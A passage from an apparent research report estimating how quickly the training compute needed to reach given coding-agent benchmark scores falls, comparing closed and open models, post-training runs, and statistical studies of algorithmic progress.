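(3.4 × 10^25) / (5.4 × 10^23) ≈ 63

The models came out about 11 months apart, so t is 11/12 of a year and

r = 63^(12/11) ≈ 92 times per year

The low end of the range uses Epoch AI's lowest value for Claude, 1.1 × 10^25, and the highest for the Qwen model, 8.1 × 10^23. These give a 14-fold fall in compute, or 17-fold a year. The opposite extremes, 1.0 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^23, give a 280-fold fall, or about 460-fold a year.

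The same steps give the other rows of the table. Ranges are in brackets.

| Closed model | Open model | Months apart | Fall in compute | Catch-up rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B | 11 | 11 (3–14) | 13 (3–18) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 15 | 67 (9–170) | 29 (6–60) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 11 | 63 (14–280) | 92 (17–460) |
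| Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 8.6 (0.9–34) | 18 (0.8–110) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 | 77 (8–310) | 115 (9–520) |

The ranges come from different kinds of evidence. GPT-4o's range, 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range, 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, is derived from its training cost, which avoids the circularity of estimates based on test scores. Claude Sonnet 4 has no published range, so the table uses 1 × 10^25, the low end of Epoch AI's guess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2 × 10^26, the high end of its guess for Opus 4. For the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, the central figures are based on an assumed 36 trillion tokens, and the high figures on twice as many.

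Each range combines the most favourable errors on one side with the least favourable on the other, so it is probably too wide. Even so, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are unreliable. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in "Speculative" estimates, so the model's training compute could be as low as 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In that case, Qwen3.5-27B needed more compute than the model it matched.

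The size of the fall depends heavily on the type of open model. Dense models needed about a tenth of the closed model's compute, while sparse models with 3 billion active parameters needed between a sixtieth and an eightieth. A dense model with 27 billion parameters requires nine times as much arithmetic per token as a model with 3 billion active, which accounts for the whole difference between the two matches to Claude Sonnet 4. Any single catch-up rate taken from release records therefore depends on the type of model chosen. The rate is defined by the least compute known to reach a score, which favours sparse models.

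The pair from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Qwen3-Coder-Next is the most useful of the five because it alone spans more than a year. Its rate of 29 times a year corresponds to a halving time of about two and a half months, but this is a rough figure. The rate could be too low, because Qwen3-Coder-Next scores over 20 points more than the 49 percent it had to reach, and a less capable model could presumably have reached that level with less compute, or sooner. It could also be too high, because the compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well be an overestimate, as the previous section explained, and the one for Qwen3-Coder-Next leaves out its reinforcement learning.

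### Yearly rates among open models

Comparing open models with each other avoids having to guess the training compute of closed ones. The earlier model in each comparison can be any size, as long as its developer has published enough to estimate its compute.

DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025 and reported a score of 57.6 percent. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-Coder-Next passed that score about eight months later with an estimated 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Compute fell 6.1-fold, which is a rate of 6.1^(12/8), or about 15-fold a year. Across the range of token counts for the Qwen model, the rate is between 8-fold and 28-fold a year. The comparison is only approximate because the two developers used different scaffolds and R1-0528's score was unusually sensitive to the scaffold.

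The Qwen3-Coder-Next technical report allows a cleaner comparison because Alibaba reran the competing models with the same scaffolds. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters and builds on DeepSeek-V3, so its cumulative training compute is at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 70.2% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 67.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |
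| OpenHands | 72.6% | 71.3% | 74.6% |

The Qwen model therefore did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 with 4 to 9 times less compute. DeepSeek had released V3.2 only about two months earlier, so the comparison shows how widely training compute can differ between developers at nearly the same time. It isn't a credible estimate of the annual decline, because even a fourfold fall in two months would be more than 4,000-fold a year. Some of the apparent decline in any such series comes from this difference between developers.

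Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next can also be compared with the company's older Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, released in July 2025, for which Alibaba reported a little under 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. In the technical report, Qwen3-Coder-Next scores higher on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing in several languages (66.2 against 60.4), and slightly lower on the English version of FullStackBench, which covers a wide range of programming tasks (60.6 against 62.5). Overall, the two models look similar in ability. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 3 billion active parameters, down from 35 billion in the older model, so each token takes 11.7 times less arithmetic.

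The fall in total training compute depends on how many tokens each model was trained on. If both were trained on the same number, compute fell the full 11.7-fold in six and a half months, or about 93-fold a year. If the newer model was trained on twice as many tokens, compute fell 5.8-fold, or about 26-fold a year. With four times as many, it fell 2.9-fold, or about 7-fold a year.

However, Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on data produced with Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, which it used to rewrite web pages, write questions and answers, and generate worked examples of agents solving coding tasks. As with any distillation, a developer saves compute only if it already has the teacher model, though anyone could have downloaded this one.

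Other pairs of open models show no fall in compute. Alibaba presents Qwen3.6-27B as better at coding than its own Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has almost 15 times as many parameters, and reports scores of 77.2 percent for the smaller model and 76.2 percent for the larger. But the smaller model uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while the larger uses only 17 billion. If Alibaba trained both on the same number of tokens, the smaller model took about 1.6 times as much compute. Vals AI measured the same score, 70.0 percent, for Qwen3.6-27B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the base training of Qwen3.6-27B took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. A law that limits training compute would treat these two models almost identically, despite the difference in size.

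The open and closed comparisons give roughly similar yearly rates. Among open models, compute fell 15-fold and 26-fold a year, which is within the earlier table's range of 13 to 115 and close to the 29-fold rate of the longest pair. The comparisons agree less well on the size of the fall. At the pace from R1-0528 to Qwen3-Coder-Next, compute would fall about 12-fold in 11 months, while the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a 63-fold fall over the same period.

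The most likely reason is that the comparisons start from different models. DeepSeek-V3 used about a tenth of the compute estimated for the Claude models of early 2025, and only comparisons that start from Claude include this gap. Part of the gap may be real, if the Claude models were larger than coding alone required or DeepSeek had better methods, and part may be error in the compute estimates for closed models. Release records don't show how much is error, so comparisons between open models are the safer guide to how quickly methods improved.

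Some of the open models' efficiency may come from closed models. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* notes that efficient Chinese models might benefit from research and development at Western companies. If they do, a series of only open models still depends on compute that other companies used.

### Scores that small open models have not matched

A catch-up rate can be calculated only for a score that someone has matched, so the first table's five levels exclude unmatched scores. If some scores take three years to match, any series compiled after two years will omit them, and the average catch-up rate will look too fast.

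Closed models have since moved well beyond 77 percent. Keenable lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9 percent and Opus 4.6 at 81.42, and Anthropic reports 87.6 percent for Opus 4.7. On the Vals AI leaderboard, as of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol has 96.2. Some open-weight models have kept up, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4 percent and Kimi K3 with 93.4, but they are very large. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released on August 14, 2026, has 86.0 percent.

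The small open model Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.7 on Vals AI's scaffold, where Opus 4.7 scored 82.0 percent. Anthropic, however, reports 87.6 percent for Opus 4.7, which is higher than any score reported for Qwen3.8-27B, and Alibaba's model card gives no SWE-bench Verified score. The earlier pattern continued into the summer of 2026, at least on Vals AI's scaffold. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 76.4 percent there, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 78.2 percent. Qwen3.6-27B scored below both, but Qwen3.8-27B passed them, at most nine months after Opus 4.5 and six months after Opus 4.6.

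The nearest candidate above 86 percent is GLM 5.3 Flash, which scored 92.0 percent. Its test runs cost Vals AI about 2 cents per task, compared with 34 cents for the full GLM 5.3, so it probably has few active parameters. But the price of running a model depends on many things besides its size, and can't be used to estimate how many tokens the developer trained it on.

An unmatched score still contains some information. Suppose a developer reaches a score with C1 FLOP, and after t years nobody has reached it with C* or less. The least compute that suffices is then more than C*, so

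r < (C1/C*)^(1/t)

If the first run to reach a score took 10^26 FLOP and no run of up to 10^25 FLOP has matched that score a year later, the catch-up rate is below 10 times a year. This bound holds only if capable developers have tried to match the score with that much compute. It also requires an estimate of the first run's compute (C1), which is missing for the closed models of 2026.

It is also too early to conclude anything from the lack of a match for the newest scores. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, so with lags of seven to eleven months, a small open model would reach its score between February and June 2027. The bias is thus modest for the five levels up to 77 percent, which were all matched within a year, but it becomes serious when someone applies the resulting rate to harder tasks. If any ability needs a very large model, it would be the last to show up in the data.

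Future matching scores on SWE-bench Verified may never settle this, because the top models have so few tasks left to solve. Vals AI has stopped running new models on it for that reason. OpenAI stopped using it earlier, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro.

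### The record on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro works in much the same way but has longer and harder tasks, so scores are lower. All the scores in the table come from Alibaba's publications. Alibaba measured them itself, except for Opus 4.6's, which is the officially reported score.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | SWE-bench Pro | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Undisclosed | 50.5% | SWE-agent |
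| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 37 billion | 46.0% | SWE-agent |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 47.3% | SWE-agent |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | February 2026 | 3 billion | 42.7% | SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Undisclosed | 53.4% | Official score |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 17 billion | 50.9% | Corrected tasks |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 27 billion | 53.5% | Corrected tasks |
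| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 61.7% | Corrected tasks |

Taken at face value, the dates are similar to those on SWE-benchVerified. Qwen3.6-27B passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 after seven months and Opus 4.6 after two. The two-month lag is doubtful because Alibaba repaired some faulty tasks before testing its own models. Such repairs probably raise scores, since they tend to make unsolvable tasks solvable, and Opus 4.6's official score doesn't include them.

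The same problem affects the largest claim in the table. Qwen reports 61.7 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, eight points above Opus 4.6, and DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* also attributes the figure to Alibaba's own evaluation. The gain over Qwen3.6-27B is better evidence, because Alibaba says it tested both models on the corrected tasks with the same scaffold. That gain is also eight points, and it came in under four months with no increase in model size. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the same model card lists Qwen3.8-27B at 73.0 percent and Opus 4.6 at 78.2 percent.

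SWE-bench Pro provides much weaker evidence of a fall in compute. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 have no compute estimates, so no rate can be calculated for the closed models. Among the open models, Qwen3-Coder-Next trails DeepSeek-V3.2 with SWE-agent, 42.7 percent to 46.0, but leads with mini-SWE-agent, 38.7 to 32.4. The 4- to 9-fold saving on SWE-bench Verified therefore holds only with mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but again uses more arithmetic per token. Showing a clear fall would require a model with few active parameters to reach the 53 to 62 percent that the 27-billion-parameter models now score.

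## Training runs that turn a released model into a coding agent

Large developers rarely reveal how much of a coding score comes from base training and how much from later work. Academic groups and small organisations make the split easier to see because they train someone else's released model on software tasks and report what they added. In the runs whose compute can be estimated, the added training took about a thousandth or less of the compute used to train the released model. Some of these projects still raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from about 6 percent to about 60 percent.

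### Fine-tuning on recorded solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate complete recordings of successful attempts at a task. Each recording, called a trajectory, includes the issue, the reasoning, every command and edit, and the computer's output. The recordings usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher, so this is a form of distillation.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in detail. The researchers began with public collections of GitHub issues and artificial bugs. Each task came with the project's code and tests in a container, an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs. Two open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, acted as teachers and attempted each issue 3 to 12 times. The researchers discarded attempts that failed the tests, contained malformed commands, or ran past 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. They also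 dropped issues that the teachers always or never solved, leaving 12,567 recorded attempts.

Song and colleagues then trained the student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to predict the next token of each recording, as in base training. They excluded the computer's output from the prediction so that the model would learn to choose commands rather than predict what a program prints. After five passes through the data, its score rose from 6.2 to 57.8 percent. When they instead drew successful recordings at random, without selecting issues by difficulty, the model reached 54.2 percent.

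Most groups keep only recordings that pass the tests, but Ai2, a non-profit research institute, found that this filtering matters less than it seems. *Open Coding Agents* describes how Ai2 took functions from existing projects, used a list of 51 common kinds of bug to generate tasks about them, and trained models called SERA on recordings whose patches were only partly correct. The models improved with more of this data just as they did with fully tested data.

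### Reinforcement learning from test results

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times instead of imitating recordings. It receives a reward of 1 for a patch that passes all the tests and 0 for any other.

The training software then compares the attempts at the same task, usually with a version of an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In the version that Song and colleagues used, each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts:

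advantage = R − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Here R is the attempt's reward and G is the number of attempts. If one of four attempts passes, its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed attempt's advantage is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The software makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore works only if the model can already solve some tasks some of the time, which is one reason to fine-tune it first.

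Song and colleagues did so, and reinforcement learning then raised their model's score from 57.8 to 61.4 percent. Early in this phase, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of time or turns before the model submitted a patch, because it kept writing and rewriting tests. In 24.3 percent of these attempts, the model had already fixed the issue. When unsubmitted attempts received no reward, training eventually collapsed. The group solved this by grading the code as the model had left it and giving half the reward if it passed.

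The cloud company Together AI and a group called Agentica trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports that the trained model reached 42.2 percent. According to the model's public description, *DeepSWE Preview*, 200 training steps raised the score by about 20 points, so it must have started at about 22 percent. The project's better-known figure of 59 percent comes from generating several attempts per task and selecting one.

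The most recent of these experiments started from a much stronger model. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 57.2 percent of the 397 benchmark tasks in the final test. Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task, for a total of 10,240 attempts. The average score rose to 60.2 percent with an existing set of training tasks and to 62.6 percent with a set in which the group had removed or repaired faulty tasks.

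### Scores before and after training

| Model | Starting model | Added training | Starting score | Final score | Start as share of final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Dev-32B (2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fine-tuning | 6.6% | 36.6% | 18% |
| DeepSWE (July 2025) | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | About 22% | 42.2% | About half |
| SERA-32B (January 2026) | Qwen3, 32 billion | Fine-tuning | – | 54.2% | – |
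| SWE-Master-32B (2026) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Both | 6.2% | 61.4% | 10% |
| OpenSWE-32B (March 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | – | 62.4% | – |
| OpenSWE-72B (March 2026) | Qwen2.5-72B | Fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, checked tasks (November 2026) | Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 62.6% | 91% |

SWE-Dev-32B is the oldest model in the table. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Dev*) trained it on recordings from DeepSeek-V3. It scored 34.0 percent with up to 30 rounds of interaction per task, just above GPT-4o's 33.2 percent. Raising the limit to 75 rounds increased its score to 36.6 percent without further training.

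Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present the OpenSWE models in *daVinci-Env*. They had a teacher model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times, and kept the successful recordings from tasks it solved in only one or two attempts. They then fine-tuned two base models on about 13,000 recordings, in five passes. The base models had learned to continue text but had not been trained as assistants, so their scores before fine-tuning would not be very informative.

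SERA-32B scored 49.5 percent with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and 54.2 percent with 64,000. Ai2 measured Mistral's Devstral Small 2 at 50.0 percent under the lower limit, while Mistral reports 68.0 percent. SERA's figures are therefore hard to compare with those of the OpenSWE models, which had 128,000 tokens. If SERA's starting model was as good as DeepSWE's, it scored about two-fifths of SERA's final result before training.

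### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Two of the projects report hardware time, so the chips-and-time formula gives their added compute. According to *SERA* (2026), generating the data and training SERA-32B took 40 GPU-days and cost $2,000 in total. That is 960 GPU-hours, or 3.46 × 10^6 seconds. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit format. At an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, the compute is

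(3.46 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP

Qwen3-32B took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the added compute is 0.015 percent of that. Even if the chips had run at peak speed throughout, instead of at the assumed utilisation, the share would be only 0.05 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used between 168 and 401 GPU-hours per run on AMD's MI355X, a chip with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format. At 10 percent utilisation, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the longest run comes to

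(401 × 3,600) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.1 ≈ 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP

and the shortest to 1.5 × 10^20. Counting tokens gives an even lower figure. If all 10,240 attempts had filled the limit of 128,000 tokens, the model would have generated and trained on 1.3 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP, although this leaves out attention and some smaller steps. Utilisation was therefore probably below 10 percent. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-9B on 36 trillion tokens, its base training took 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as the longest run by the higher estimate.

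OpenSWE's training made five passes through 13,000 recordings of at most 128,000 tokens each, or at most 8.3 billion tokens in total. The 6-FLOP formula therefore gives at most 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. Attention could more than double this figure if every recording were the maximum length, but most successful attempts are probably much shorter.

| Run | Added compute, FLOP | Compute behind the starting model, FLOP | Share |
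|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 1.0 × 10^21 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 0.015% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^20 to 3.6 × 10^20 | About 1.9 × 10^24 | 0.01–0.02% |
| OpenSWE-32B | Up to 1.6 × 10^21, without attention | 3.5 × 10^24 | Up to 0.05% |
| OpenSWE-72B | Up to 3.6 × 10^21, without attention | 7.9 × 10^24 | Up to 0.05% |

The SERA figure includes the compute used to generate its training data, but the OpenSWE figures don't. GLM-4.7 made about 181,000 attempts at the 45,320 OpenSWE tasks. If it has 32 billion active parameters, like GLM-4.5, and processed 100,000 tokens per attempt, these attempts took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU AI Act does, could roughly double OpenSWE-32B's added compute, but the total would still be tiny compared with the compute used to train the base model.

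### How scores grow with more data

Extra recordings help less and less. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 13.0 percent with 574 recordings and 22.8 percent with 16,639. Each doubling of the data added about 2 points. If the trend continued, another 10 points would require more than 500,000 recordings. Selecting good recordings was much more efficient, as the same kind of model reached 21.2 percent with only 2,300 recordings whose patches had passed the tests.

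Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call log-linear: the score rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. They fitted a line to each of four combinations of model and scaffold, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, and saw no sign that the gains were ending. Each step uses 128 recordings, so one pass through the data takes about 100 steps, and the longest curves extend to about 540. The trend may therefore reflect repeated training on the same recordings as much as training on new ones.

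Song and colleagues, by contrast, saw their gains flatten beyond 48,000 training samples. They report about 60,000 samples in total, which is close to five passes through their 12,567 recordings. If they counted repeats, the flattening doesn't show that new recordings would have stopped helping. Neither experiment shows how far fine-tuning on new data could raise scores.

The source of the data made a clearer difference. Fu and colleagues trained the same models on SWE-rebench, an older public collection of tasks, and tested all of them with the SWE-agent scaffold:

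| Training data | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

With the better data, the smaller model came within a point of the larger model trained on the older data. The larger model's base training had taken 2.3 times as much compute, so the better post-training data made up for most of that difference. With the OpenHands scaffold, however, the smaller model remained 2.6 points behind.

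### What the training environments cost

Preparing the tasks can cost far more than the training. To build an environment from an old pull request, someone has to recreate the project as it was at the time, with the right versions of its dependencies, and work out how to run the relevant tests. Fu and colleagues automated this with agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2, which read each project's documentation and wrote a test script and instructions for building the container. As with SWE-bench, the tests had to fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Another agent checked that the script had run the tests and not just reported success.

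On 64 machines, the system processed about 572,000 pull requests in two weeks and produced 45,320 usable environments. This cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. Sampling the teacher's attempts and selecting among them cost another $576,000. The total was $1.47 million, or about $113 for each of the 13,000 recordings. Ai2, which didn't need working tests, puts the cost of 8,000 recordings for a single project at $1,300, or 16 cents each.

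OpenSWE's added work looks negligible when measured in FLOP, but it cost $1.47 million. At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, that would rent enough H100 time for about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a third of the compute used for the base training of Qwen2.5-32B. FLOP counts leave out much of this expense because it went into preparing data. Most of the expense need not be repeated, because Fu and colleagues published the environments for other teams to train on.

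Environments that pass automatic checks can still train models to do the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues had two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine the tests in SWE-Gym, a widely used training collection, and confirmed suspected faults by running alternative fixes. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55 percent had a test that rejected correct solutions. One task was to add a warning about an outdated feature in the data library pandas, but the hidden test required the exact wording the project later chose. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning, but only the two that matched the wording passed. Four of the other six failed solely because of the wording.

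The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, or roughly $3,000 for the 2,265 tasks that entered it. Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.8 percent on the second version of SWE-bench Pro before training, 53.5 percent after training on the original tasks, and 56.2 percent after training on the checked tasks. These are averages of three runs each, and the results of individual runs overlapped, but training on the checked tasks also produced a higher score on SWE-bench Verified.

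### How much the starting model contributed

In the table of scores, the starting model's score is between 10 and 91 percent of the final score. A low share does not mean that the added training created nearly all of the ability, because models with similar starting scores can finish far apart after training with the same method. The strongest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied their method to several models of similar size. GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B all started between 1.2 and 1.8 percent but finished at 13.6, 18.0 and 23.4 percent. Model size also made a difference for Song and colleagues, whose method took a model with 4 billion parameters to 33.4 percent and one with 32 billion to 61.4 percent.

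More likely, the older models knew a good deal about programming but couldn't carry out a long task with tools. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B solved 61 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Fine-tuning on OpenSWE raised this to 91 percent, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 83.6. SERA's success with partly correct patches also suggests that models mainly learned a way of working from the recordings.

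Newer models have often been trained as agents before release. Qwen3.5-9B started at 57.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, probably in large part because Alibaba had trained it this way. Zhang and colleagues trained it for a few hundred more GPU-hours, which raised its score by only 3 to 5 points. Their run needed little compute partly because Alibaba had already done much of the post-training.

Scores have also risen without a change in the starting model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 20.6 percent after fine-tuning on SWE-Gym in 2024, 36.6 percent as SWE-Dev-32B in 2025 and 61.4 percent as SWE-Master in 2026. The improvement came from what researchers did after the base training and from the better teacher models they could use.

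This explains part of the lag in the release records, as it did for the matches to GPT-4o. OpenSWE-32B matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in March 2026, but Alibaba had published its starting model, Qwen2.5, five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. In the meantime, developers lacked a good enough set of recordings. GLM-4.7, the teacher model that produced them, didn't yet exist when Qwen2.5 was released.

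Scale-SWE, which Fu and colleagues list for comparison, has the lowest cumulative compute of any agent of this kind. Its developers raised the score of a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 22.0 to 64.0 percent. That model's base training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 52 times less than the central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but about 650 times more than the added compute of SERA-32B.

Once a capable model is public, a small team can turn it into a good coding agent with around 10^21 FLOP or less, and the run would hardly count under a law that measured only added compute. None of these projects produced such an agent from scratch with that much compute. 10^21 FLOP would be enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens, roughly 1/200 of the text Alibaba used for Qwen3.

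## Statistical estimates of the yearly decline across many models

Release records give a yearly rate for one pair of models at a time, so one unusual model can distort the result. Several research groups have instead fitted trends to dozens or hundreds of models, mostly using general tests rather than coding tests alone. Their central estimates of the yearly fall in compute range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. The figures in policy documents depend on which studies they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. A hundredfold fall takes 4.2 years at the 3-fold rate and a little over 13 months at the 60-fold rate.

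### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model by its loss, which is low when the model predicts unfamiliar text well. Loss falls fairly regularly as developers add parameters and training text, and the study added time to this relationship. In simplified form:

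loss = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Of these, g and h measure how quickly better methods made each parameter and each token more effective. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two improvements together reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about e^(g+h) a year.

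*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold decline per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI lists a much wider interval for the same study, 1.5 to 64, calculated with newer data.

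The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. One of the study's authors now calls this assumption "clearly false" and accepts that it could bias the estimate in either direction. One critic estimates that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

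The study's scope limits its use for coding agents more than its assumptions do. It covers only base training and ends in 2023, before developers began relying on reinforcement learning to produce agents. A model can also become much better at repairing software without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with test results. Individual benchmarks are usable for only a year or two before the best models solve nearly everything, so the group combined 38 of them into a single scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

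score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a constant for each benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The group fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models. GPT-4o came out at 1.77, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

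They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with more compute when the method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method and data. The compute F needed to reach a fixed capability C is therefore F = e^((C − b)/k). If b rises by Δb in a year, this compute falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To find k, the group needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The yearly fall in compute is therefore

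e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6 times. Because k is in the exponent, the result depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies it:

| Models used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall per year, most capable models | Fall per year, models with the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) |

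Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less than the other two but found no good reason to exclude it, so their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date and averages about 9 times a year. This is closer to a catch-up rate, since the smallest run that reaches a given score usually comes from a developer with unusually good methods.

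The main analysis excludes models known to be distilled, though a catch-up rate should include them. Adding them and the Qwen2.5 family changed the central estimate only slightly, to a fivefold decline per year. But the original set probably already contained some distilled models, because developers often don't disclose distillation.

Other ways of fitting the same data changed the estimate more. When the group estimated k from all models together, the yearly decline was 2.7-fold for the most capable models and 3.5-fold for those with the best methods. This approach probably overstates the effect of compute, because later models had both more compute and better methods. A standard regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold yearly decline, with an interval of 7 to 40.

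The estimates disagree because compute and methods improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual procedure to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. An error in the estimated effect of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimated progress of methods. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

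### Lines through the most efficient models

Researchers can avoid estimating k by tracking the training compute of models with similar capability, much as the release-record comparisons did for coding scores. Ho and colleagues also tried this. They selected the first model in a narrow range of capability, then each later model in that range that had used less compute than all its predecessors. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line through them.

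Across the ten overlapping ranges, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The factor was 40 for the range from 1.7 to 2.0, which includes GPT-4o, and 2 for the range from 2.0 to 2.3, which includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The group considers this method unreliable and put it in an appendix. It points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold reduction would become a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

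*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this kind of line as its main method. It combines the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" or "Likely" with the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which then averaged ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, it selects the models that reached at least that score with less compute than any earlier model.

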